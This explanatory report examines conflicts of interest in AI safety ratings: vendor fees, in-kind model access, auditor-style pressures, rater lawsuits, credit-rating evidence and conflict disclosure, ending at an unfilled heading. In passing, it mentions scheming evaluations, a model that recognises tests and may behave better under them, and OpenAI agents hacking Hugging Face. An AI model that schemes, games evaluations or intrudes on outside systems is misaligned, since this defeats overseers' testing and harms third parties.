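# Commercial conflicts of interest in AI safety ratings: paid placement, commissioned assessments and vendor rebuttals

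## What AI safety ratings are and who pays for them

An AI safety rating is a published grade, score or rank for the safety of an AI product, or for the conduct of the company that makes it. The rater is the organisation that publishes the rating, and the vendor is the company being assessed, whether or not it pays. Parents, school districts, corporate security teams and legislators use ratings because they can rarely test AI products themselves. Testing requires specialist staff and a lot of computing power, and testing an unreleased model also requires the vendor's permission.

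Many AI safety raters turn to vendors for the funding and model access they need. A rater may charge the companies it grades, accept their donations, or use their models for free. These ties don't prove that a grade is wrong, but they give readers reason to ask how the rater arrived at it. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of rating and where the money comes from.

### Four kinds of rating

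Some ratings grade a company as a whole. One is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, from whistleblower policies to the watermarking of AI output. It used public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains, each deciding how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

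The institute can grade a company that refuses to cooperate, but to do so it has to take official statements as true, and it acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Its indicators also reward cooperation, including whether a company answered the institute's own survey and how far it supports outside safety researchers with funding and model access. The same funding or access that ties one rater to a company can therefore raise the company's grade from another rater.

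Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes a product rating for parents and teachers. Researchers at this US nonprofit pose as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers, where possible using accounts with age protections switched on. They rate each product on a five-step scale from Minimal to Unacceptable risk. They set the overall level by weighing how bad each harm would be against how often it occurs, rather than by averaging. A severe harm rates as Unacceptable even if it is infrequent, and a limited harm rates no worse than Moderate even if it is close to certain. The work is now part of a Youth AI Safety Institute, which has a budget of $20 million a year and counts Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its funders, as Hendrix reported in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (2026).

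Business buyers want ratings they can use in purchasing decisions. RiskRubric, a model scorecard from the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, gives each AI model a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. The alliance built the first version with the firms Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma (Cloud Security Alliance, *RiskRubric Overview*, 2025). It initially covered more than 40 models (Sima, *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, 2025). The tests gave each model over 1,000 prompts to measure how much its answers varied, and over 200 adversarial prompts to try to trick it into breaking its rules. The score combined six "pillars": security (25 percent), reliability and privacy (20 percent each), transparency and safety (15 percent each), and reputation (5 percent).

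*RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes a second version of the rating, planned for launch in the third quarter of 2026. It drops reputation, which had mixed the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour, and adds "excessive agency", a measure of whether a system stays within its assigned scope. Security falls to 20 percent of the score, and the other five pillars count for 16 percent each. More important for conflicts of interest, partner firms run the tests with their own tools, while the alliance governs the method. The first partners are Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. Each firm must keep its raw results for audit, produce reasonably stable scores on repeat runs, and disclose when it scores its own products or those of an affiliate. Catteddu lists no duty to disclose when a firm scores its customers or competitors. Tumeryk also helped shape the scoring rules, since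 its chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for the new version (Tarre, *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*, 2026).

Vendors have the most control over evaluations that need a developer's cooperation. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. METR's *Why donate?* lists among its recent work a pilot assessment of the agents that AI companies use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. In July 2026 it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and pre-release versions of the model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that it had no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. This finding places the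 model level with others, so readers can use it as they would a letter grade.

### Who pays, and who can stop paying

AI safety ratings can be funded by the party being graded (vendor-pays) or by those who use the grade (buyer-pays), but few raters fit either description neatly.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds private benchmarks of professional work and has begun to test for cyber and mental-health risks, also collects fees from model developers. Inc. Russia reported that its co-founder Rayan Krishnan likens this to a student paying the College Board to sit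 the SAT. But losing any one student would matter little to the College Board, whereas losing a single large developer could matter a great deal to a start-up with a few dozen employees.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept in-kind support (model access, computing credits or staff time). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens, the units of text used to meter model use. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR wrote that such access and its work on unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship" with the companies.

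Governments also pay for some of the work. METR has a contract with the European AI Office that provides a small part of its income. The UK's AI Safety Institute contracted Apollo Research to develop tests for deception.

| Funding route | Example | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fees | Apollo Research asks for fair market value | The vendor, by not ordering the next evaluation |
| Vendor donations | Common Sense Media takes money from some makers of the products it rates | The vendor, when a gift or pledge runs out |
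| In-kind support | METR uses free tokens and model access | The vendor, at any time unless a contract fixes the term |
| Buyer subscriptions | Sima promised full test data to enterprise users and left the core ratings free | Each subscriber separately |
| Philanthropy | METR draws on foundations, pooled funds and individuals | Each donor, usually at the end of a grant |
| Government | METR advises the European AI Office under contract | The agency, or the legislature that sets its budget |

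RiskRubric is only an approximate example of buyer subscriptions, since Sima named no price for the test data. In-kind support deserves more attention than the missing dollar figure in its row suggests, because a rater that loses a fee or grant can look for another customer or funder, but only the vendor can supply a model it has not released.

How much an evaluator depends on one client matters as well as the type of funding. Apollo's page lists 16 evaluations from August 2024 to July 2026 for system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models. Twelve concern OpenAI models, three Anthropic models and one a Meta model. The list does not show what anyone paid, so it cannot show each company's share of Apollo's revenue, but if OpenAI went elsewhere, Apollo would lose most of this work.

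Equity investment is another source of money. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and that it had raised a seed round to build tools for monitoring AI agents. It is offering those tools first to leading companies that build or use agents, which may well include companies whose models it evaluates. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and part of its research. Investors cannot order a better grade for anyone, but they need Apollo to find customers, which puts commercial pressure on it.

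### How small the raters are

AI evaluation drew little attention within the industry until the late summer of 2026. Evaluators were already attracting money before Anthropic pledged in September to embed outside evaluators and other leading companies backed the idea. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The two figures are not fully comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

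In the same month, Krishnan (2026) announced in *Series A* a $40 million funding round for Vals AI at a valuation of $400 million. Revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, though Krishnan did not give the amount. CNBC reported that the company's staff had grown from eight to roughly 30 within the year.

These sums are large for the raters but tiny for the companies they assess. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* noted early in 2026 that OpenAI alone had raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion. That round was about a thousand times the Vals round and METR's commitments combined. A $1 million contract would equal one part in 110,000 of OpenAI's round but 7 percent of METR's 2024 income, so a rater of that size would notice losing it.

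Anthropic is directly paying a specialist business of the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. But Anthropic said in its announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, CNBC reported. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether the business will "dry up".

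### Conflict of interest, bias and honest error

An auditor with that worry has a conflict of interest. The term means a tie that gives a rater a reason to favour or harm a vendor, and it applies whether or not the rater ever acts on the reason. Bias is an actual lean in the grades that follows from such a tie. Honest error is any other gap between the grade and the truth. A simple sum keeps them apart:

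published grade = true safety + bias + honest error

A conflict of interest is a reason to suspect that a rating is biased, but it is not itself a bias. A rater with a large contract has a conflict even if it grades with perfect fairness.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists ties that can weaken scrutiny without any fraud: dependence on one company's contracts, equity holdings and the prospect of a later job with the vendor. It cites research on financial auditing, where such incentives biased findings towards what management wanted. That evidence concerns company accounts, so applying it to AI ratings is an inference, though a reasonable one.

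Honest error is hard to separate from bias because it may not cancel out over many tests. Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its grade will be too high every time, even if the rater is impartial. Errors can also lower a vendor's grade. A company with good practices that publishes little about them may do badly on a report card that relies on public documents. A run of generous grades is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself. Stronger evidence would be a pattern of raters giving more generous grades to vendors that pay them.

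A reader can therefore check for conflicts of interest, bias and error in different ways. Contracts, shareholdings and donor lists reveal a conflict before any testing starts. Detecting bias requires comparing many grades given to paying and non-paying vendors with similar products. Repeat tests catch some errors. But RiskRubric's requirement that scores be stable, for example, would not expose a scanner that made the same mistake on every run or favoured the same vendor each time.

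### Three points of influence

A vendor can exert influence at three points before a grade is published. The first is placement, the decision about which products appear in a list and where. In paid placement, the vendor gives money or another benefit in exchange for inclusion, position, prominence or timing. The second is commissioning, in which the vendor requests the evaluation and helps choose the evaluator or the scope, with or without a fee. Several evaluators voluntarily disclose such conditions under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The third is rebuttal, when the vendor sees a draft grade after testing and can answer or contest it.

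An invented case illustrates paid placement, a commissioned assessment and a vendor rebuttal. Lanternlist ranks homework chatbots for schools, and Brightmoor makes one of them. Brightmoor pays $5,000 a month for a "featured" box that sits above the ranking whatever the chatbot's grade. It then asks Lanternlist for a full safety evaluation and provides free access, on the understanding that the tests will cover typed chat but not the voice mode, where Brightmoor's filters are newer. Lanternlist runs 400 prompts, and the chatbot fails 40 of them, or 10 percent, which means a C. Brightmoor sees the draft and objects that 12 of the failed prompts were ambiguous. Lanternlist agrees and removes them, which lowers the failure rate to 7.2 percent (28 of 388 prompts), under the 8 percent limit for a B.

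Nobody in this story lied, and all 12 objections may have been valid. But Brightmoor had no reason to look for ambiguous prompts among the 360 its chatbot passed, and Lanternlist did not check those either, so the corrections could only raise the grade. A school that sees a B and a featured box cannot know about the fee, the untested voice mode or the 12 missing prompts.

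## What a rater stands to lose from a low grade

When Lanternlist raised Brightmoor's chatbot from a C to a B, it also kept a customer that pays $5,000 a month. A real rater can lose more than fees over a low grade. The vendor can delay access to its next model, give other work to the rater's competitors, stop hiring the rater's staff, or sue. The vendor rarely needs to threaten any of this, because a rater that depends on it can see the risk.

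### Fees, access and other business

Companies have long chosen their own auditors, and US law requires listed companies to hire outside auditors at their own expense. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite research showing that a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Some auditors also offer a cheap audit to win a client and hope to earn the money back later, a practice called low-balling. Some evidence suggests that low-balling makes auditors more willing to give way to the client. But Moore and colleagues concede that the evidence linking the client's power to hire and fire with worse audits is only indirect.

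AI evaluators have no comparable record yet, though people in the field expect the same pressure. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license evaluators. He told CNBC that evaluators who rely on the large labs for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in the labs' favour.

A rater that gives a low grade may risk losing other business worth more than the evaluation. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66 percent of their revenue and 70 percent of their profits from services other than auditing, so a firm that upset an audit client could lose much more than the audit. Researchers still disagree about whether high consulting fees biased the audits. Accenture is in a similar position with Anthropic. It supplies embedded evaluators and also works with another part of the company to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found no mention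 of the possible conflict in either company's press releases.

A vendor can reduce a rater's access without ending it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its tests and then got only four days, according to a disclosure that NPR described. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was punishing SecureBio. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside groups often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Because short notice is so common, a rater could not easily tell whether a vendor was in a hurry or annoyed about the last report.

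Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developers of the most advanced models largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in the argument, but the SecureBio case fits their description.

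### Jobs and personal ties

An individual analyst can have more to lose than the rater does. Moore and colleagues point out that even when an audit firm could easily survive losing a client, the career of the partner who manages the account may depend on keeping it. Auditors at all levels also take jobs with the companies they audit. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be agreeable, and having former colleagues at the client makes the two firms feel like one group.

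People also move between AI companies and evaluators, and some ties between them are personal. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine its records of the incident. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Curi also notes that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. A rule against all such ties would indeed leave few people with the skills to do the work.

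### Lawsuits over low grades

In February 2017 the computer security company CrowdStrike sued the testing firm NSS Labs to stop it publishing a comparison of security software. CrowdStrike accused NSS of accessing its software unlawfully, breaking a contract and testing improperly, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2*. A federal court in Delaware refused to block publication (CyberScoop, 2017), and NSS released the results. CrowdStrike's Falcon product scored 74.17 percent, while three rivals scored above 99 percent. But SecurityWeek noted that NSS admitted Falcon had not completed the test and that its final rating might otherwise have been different.

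The dispute lasted more than two years. In September 2018 NSS filed its own antitrust suit, accusing CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry standards body of conspiring to avoid independent tests. NSS and CrowdStrike reached a confidential settlement in May 2019, and NSS retracted its result (Dark Reading, *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*, 2019). CrowdStrike's lawyers write in *Injunction & Public Apology* that the settlement required NSS to acknowledge publicly that its testing was incomplete and inaccurate. They say CrowdStrike later went back to court to enforce the deal and won an injunction and legal fees. NSS dropped its antitrust suit in December 2019 (NSS Labs, 2019).

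Because the settlement is confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much the evidence led NSS to give in, and how much the cost of continuing the case did. The test did have a flaw, which NSS had conceded at the start. A lawsuit can also silence a rater while it lasts. Vikram Phatak, the chief executive of NSS, said that CrowdStrike's action was "keeping us from debating the facts publicly", according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike fails in bid to stop NSS Labs from publishing test results*.

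Two suits against the research firm Gartner went better for the rater. Gartner's Magic Quadrant reports place technology vendors on a chart according to their "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". ZL Technologies, which makes email archiving software, sued after Gartner labelled it a "Niche Player". It asked for $132 million, according to Silicon Valley Watcher's *Gartner Prevails In Magic Quadrant Legal Challenge*. ZL also challenged Gartner's description of its research as independent and objective. The trial court called that description puffery, meaning sales talk too vague to be false in law, according to Tushnet (2009), *software ranking mere opinion not fact*.

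In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of ZL's lawsuit. It held that "Niche Player" was an opinion that no one could prove true or false. Only one of Gartner's 15 criteria directly concerned a vendor's product or service, and the court saw no sign that Gartner had tested any products. The court did not address whether payments affect the rankings.

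Gartner sells consulting to some of the vendors it rates. NetScout, a maker of network-monitoring software, had declined to buy any, and Gartner ranked it below some competitors in 2014. NetScout's complaint, quoted in iTnews' *Vendor sues Gartner over Magic Quadrant*, alleged a "pay-to-play" scheme in which Gartner favours vendors that spend heavily on its services and punishes those that do not.

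NetScout's evidence included internal emails in which Gartner's analysts debated the ranking and changed the weights, according to Midpage's *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner* (2020). But NetScout's own expert witness could not conclude that ratings rose with the amount vendors spent on consulting. The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled for Gartner in January 2020 because all the disputed statements were opinion, according to Penn's *Tort Law Supreme Court Opinion*.

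Gartner (2020) overstated the result when it announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity" of its research. NetScout failed to prove its case, but that does not show that Gartner was unbiased. The court could rule that Gartner's rankings were opinions without deciding whether Gartner was impartial.

The Gartner rulings are reassuring for AI raters, at least in the United States, because a letter grade that experts reach by weighing many indicators looks a lot like a Magic Quadrant position. A measured failure rate is easier to prove wrong, so a rater that publishes one probably has less protection. CrowdStrike's complaints about contracts and access did not depend on whether the rating was an opinion, and a rater that tests a product through ordinary accounts could face similar complaints if the vendor's terms of use restrict testing.

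Even a weak case costs money to defend, and NetScout's ended more than five years after the report that led to it. Readers who suspect that a vendor has bought its grade also get little help from the rulings, since a court may treat a rater's claim to be objective as puffery.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators also depend on a vendor's employees, who find records for them and explain how its systems work. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

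Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI dismissed them over their contact with evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, and he denies leaking anything. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". Wang reported a different reason, that she had opened an executive's email, and said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier.

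OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

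OpenAI looked for a leak after a press report about the design of its newest model, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni said the company's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher METR had contracted for the Hugging Face inquiry. They examined the employees' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher they suspected. OpenAI said it had not approved the messaging app, Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

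It is unclear from the public evidence which account is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the three former employees have an obvious interest in their version being believed. METR's access had already caused disagreement inside the company. An OpenAI vice president wanted to keep outsiders away from its intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. Protecting intellectual property and giving METR enough access are hard to reconcile, even when everyone acts in good faith.

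Dismissing an employee can make others less willing to talk, even when the vendor has a legitimate reason. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outside groups, and he called for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Without such rules, an evaluator doesn't know whether asking an employee for help could put that person's job at risk, and a vendor has no agreed way to tell cooperation from a leak.

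### When leniency pays

A rater with no scruples could weigh these losses as an ordinary business decision. For fees, leniency pays when:

chance of losing the customer × yearly fee × years > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

The left side is what the rater expects to lose by giving an honest low grade. The chance of losing the customer should be only the extra chance that the low grade creates, since some customers would leave anyway. The right side is what the rater expects to lose by inflating the grade. Exposure means that readers find out about the inflation and stop trusting the rater.

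Suppose Brightmoor's business with Lanternlist has grown to $200,000 a year and would normally last another five years. A low grade would make Brightmoor 30 percentage points more likely to leave at once. There is a 5 percent chance of exposure, which would cost Lanternlist $4 million in lost readers and customers.

Cost of an honest grade: 0.3 × $200,000 × 5 = $300,000

Cost of a lenient grade: 0.05 × $4 million = $200,000

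Leniency is $100,000 cheaper for the rater than honesty. It remains cheaper until the chance of exposure reaches 7.5 percent, when each has an expected cost of $300,000. If Brightmoor paid only $50,000 a year, the cost of honesty would fall to $75,000, and honesty would be cheaper. The same rater might therefore have good reason to be strict with small customers and lenient with large ones.

The formula omits legal costs, but they are easy to add. If an honest low grade also brought a 5 percent chance of a lawsuit that cost $2 million, the left side would rise by $100,000, and leniency would be more profitable as long as the chance of exposure stayed below 10 percent. The formula also omits the loss of access to models, which is harder to price. METR takes no fees from AI companies, so its loss under the formula is zero, although losing access to unreleased models would end some of its most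 important work.

A lenient grade may also attract other vendors that want the same treatment, and an honest one may win over readers who had doubted the rater. Exposure can also be partial. If someone found the 12 deleted prompts in Brightmoor's evaluation, Lanternlist could call the deletions an honest correction and might well be believed. The harm to a school that buys an unsafe chatbot is not a loss to the rater unless it leads to exposure.

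The formula also assumes that the person who sets the grade thinks like the owner of the business. An analyst who would lose a bonus this year may care little about damage to the rater's name five years from now. Moore and colleagues add that people facing a sure loss tend to risk a worse one to avoid it. An auditor who expects to lose the client today may therefore prefer to risk a scandal later, even when the formula shows that honesty is better for the business.

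### Evidence that payment changes grades

Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, are a good test because the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) changed who paid for them. S&P at first charged the investors who used its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's, which already charged them, gave higher ratings. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's matters because a general improvement in bonds or a change in economic conditions should have affected both agencies' ratings.

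S&P's ratings rose by about 20 percent of a rating category on average, roughly the equivalent of moving one bond in five up a full category. The change was small for any one bond, but it lowered issuers' interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved them $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's standards would not easily explain that pattern.

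*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the same history. When issuers pay, they may also share more private information, so a higher rating could be a better informed one. In this study, higher ratings from agencies paid by issuers predicted higher profits in later years. Their default predictions also became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies paid by investors.

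Both explanations can be true, since payment could give the agency better information and also make it more lenient toward its best customers. The default results are strong evidence for better information, while the link to expected fees is what a conflict of interest would produce. AI raters face the same two effects, because a vendor that pays for an evaluation may also give the evaluator access to its internal systems. A higher grade after payment is therefore a reason for suspicion but not proof of bias. It would be more troubling if the higher grades were also worse at predicting which products cause harm.

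Later studies suggest that agencies gain from leniency. When Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their ratings of municipal bonds, their clients received better ratings and paid less to borrow. The agencies then earned larger fees and increased their market share, according to *Do Rating Agencies Benefit*.

Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, studied S&P after a procedural mistake damaged its reputation and shut it out of much of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages. S&P then eased its standards relative to other agencies and won back part of the business.

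### Bias without a decision to be biased

The inequality describes a rater who knowingly trades accuracy for money. Moore and colleagues think such people are the exception, at least among auditors. They argue that most professionals are subject to "moral seduction", in which they do not notice the gradual pressure on their judgement and sincerely believe they are being fair.

Part of the problem is selective scrutiny, in which people accept evidence for the conclusion they want and look harder for faults in evidence against it. Studies have found that professional auditors do this too. Lanternlist's review had the same slant because it covered only the prompts that Brightmoor disputed.

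People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This is a problem in auditing, where the company prepares the accounts and the auditor decides whether they are acceptable. An AI evaluator is in much the same position when it reviews a developer's safety tests instead of running new ones.

Small concessions can then grow. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a client use a borderline accounting method one year. The next year the client goes slightly past the limit, and the auditor lets it pass, because objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, and by the fourth the auditor and client are hiding their past practices together. Moore and colleagues suggest, but do not demonstrate, that this may be how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to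 approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which affiliation with an interested party shifted participants' judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. However, an experiment cannot reproduce a career of dealing with one client.

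If this account is right, a search for incriminating emails will miss most bias, because raters who have deceived themselves won't have written any. Penalties for fraud would also have little effect on people who think they are honest. Moore and colleagues favour rules that change the situation, such as requiring companies to switch audit firms on a fixed schedule. They also want legally protected internal reviewers whose views the auditors cannot easily guess. Andersen had an internal standards group, but senior managers overruled its advice on Enron.

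### Whether reputation keeps raters honest

Raters can reasonably reply that a rating is worth buying only if readers believe it, so selling good grades would destroy the value of their product. In Cole and Cooley's economic model in *Rating Agencies*, reputation ensures that credit ratings reflect sound assessments, even when issuers pay. Some distortion remains in the model because an issuer that has bought a rating does not have to reveal it.

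METR's recent history suggests that a critical report does not scare off every vendor. Its report on the Hugging Face incident embarrassed OpenAI and helped set off a national debate about AI safety. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. But Anthropic was under heavy public pressure to let evaluators in, and that pressure may fade.

In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) used a formal model to test the agencies' defence that concern for their reputation keeps ratings honest, and found that it holds only under some conditions. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model agencies that can understate risk to win business, issuers that can choose to buy only the most favourable rating, and investors who may take ratings at face value. In another version of the paper, they find that agencies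 inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting or when the expected damage to their reputation is smaller. They suggest that both conditions are more likely in a boom.

Many users of AI safety ratings are like those trusting investors. A parent choosing a chatbot cannot repeat the tests and may see only the final grade. A lenient grade is also less likely to be exposed than a lenient bond rating. Everyone who holds a highly rated bond finds out if it defaults, but a family may never report that a chatbot with an undeserved B gave their teenager dangerous advice. Even if they did, one bad answer would not prove the grade wrong. A rater can expect to lose little by being lenient if mistakes rarely come to light.

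The value of a rater's reputation can also change over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, tie it to fee income, the chance of default, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. AI evaluation is growing quickly, so raters can earn a lot now by signing up vendors, and analysts with the right skills can find other jobs if their employer's reputation suffers. But a young rater that expects to be in business for decades has a lot of future income to protect.

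What a rater gains from its reputation also depends on whose opinion matters. Readers value accuracy, but vendors often choose who does the next evaluation, and they may prefer a rater known for being easy to work with. If vendors can order several assessments and publish only the most favorable, an honest rater could keep readers' trust and still run short of work.

### Incentives to grade harshly

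Conflicts of interest can also push grades down, most obviously when a rater sells a remedy for the problems it finds. During the dispute with NSS Labs, George Kurtz of CrowdStrike complained that testing firms make money by selling test reports and their own security platforms. Kurtz wasn't neutral, but the incentive is real. Suppose 500 companies read a rating, and a D instead of a B leads another 2 percent of them to buy the rater's $15,000 safety filter. Those ten extra sales would bring in $150,000.

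A rater may also compete with the vendor. Elon Musk, whose company develops AI models, has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, Curi reported. The labs have the necessary expertise, but each would gain customers if a rival's model looked unsafe. They might also tacitly agree to review one another's models leniently.

Nonprofits can also have a stake in the grades they give. An organisation that campaigns for stricter control of AI gains publicity and perhaps donations when companies do badly, and an unexpectedly good report card would weaken its case. Some critics see a similar bias in evaluators with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Curi found that critics attacked individuals at METR both for those ties and for being too close to the companies. These complaints imply opposite biases, though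 a person could feel both pressures at once, and neither tie shows that METR's findings are wrong.

Charging the users of a rating does not remove the conflict of interest, because they have preferences too. An investor who owns a bond gains from a high rating, while one betting against it gains from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which the client's position biased participants' ratings when investors paid. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a doubtful rating. A school district that has already bought a chatbot might similarly welcome a good grade, and a company looking for a reason to cancel a contract might welcome a bad one.

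A rater could even profit from giving low grades to vendors that don't pay, because this gives them a reason to become customers. NetScout accused Gartner of punishing such vendors but failed to prove it. If a rater marked paying vendors up by half a grade and the others down by half a grade, any vendor could gain a full grade by becoming a customer. With equal numbers of each, the rater's average grade would still be correct.

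## Checking a rater's ties before the work starts

A rater can find most of its conflicts of interest before it starts testing, because the fees, shares, jobs and owners that could sway a grade usually predate the contract, and the rater or its staff already know about them. The rater should check for these conflicts before it signs anything, because turning down an evaluation gets harder once staff have spent weeks preparing for it.

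A rater can respond to a tie with disclosure, recusal or refusal. Disclosure leaves the tie in place but tells readers about it, so they can decide how far to discount the grade. Recusal takes a person off the work, which helps only if the tie belongs to someone the rater can replace. If Brightmoor owned a third of Lanternlist, for example, changing staff would not remove the tie. Refusal means turning down the money, the investor or the whole evaluation.

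### Listing the ties

Everyone who will test the product, review the results or approve the grade, including contractors and board members, should answer questions about their ties in writing. Someone who won't work on the evaluation should collect the answers. The rater then answers similar questions about itself. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of tie.

| Tie | What to record | Usual answer |
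|---|---|---|
| Fees and donations from the vendor or its staff | Amount, share of the rater's income, conditions | Disclose; refuse any payment that depends on the result |
| In-kind support | Market value and what the rater uses it for | Disclose what the test needs; pay for or refuse the rest |
| Shares held by staff or close relatives | Company, rough value, whether the owner can sell | Recuse until sold |
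| Past jobs and consulting | Dates, and whether the person worked on the product | Disclose; recuse if the person worked on the product |
| Job offers and job talks | Date of first contact | Recuse at once |
| Owners and investors | Size of stake, votes, board seats, rights to information | Disclose small stakes; refuse the work if the vendor or a competitor has control |
| Donors' holdings | Large donors' stakes in AI companies | Disclose; refuse money that lets a donor direct the work |

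A reader can't tell from a funder's name alone whether the funder pays for minor expenses or half the staff. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel named its funders (three governments and a foundation) but gave no amounts or conditions. It also didn't separate money from in-kind support or declare its members' own interests. They stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture.

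The rater should also ask how much each tie is worth to the person who has it. Suppose a Lanternlist analyst owns $40,000 of Brightmoor shares. A bad grade that cut the share price by 5 percent would cost the analyst $2,000. Suppose the same analyst is also discussing a job at Brightmoor that pays $80,000 a year more, and a bad grade would lower the chance of getting it by 30 percentage points. The expected loss is $24,000 in the first year alone. A form that covered only shares would miss the larger conflict.

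Ties also change during the work. A recruiter may call an analyst, or the rater may take on a new investor. Staff should therefore confirm their answers again just before publication and report any approach about a job on the day it happens.

### What AEF-1 requires

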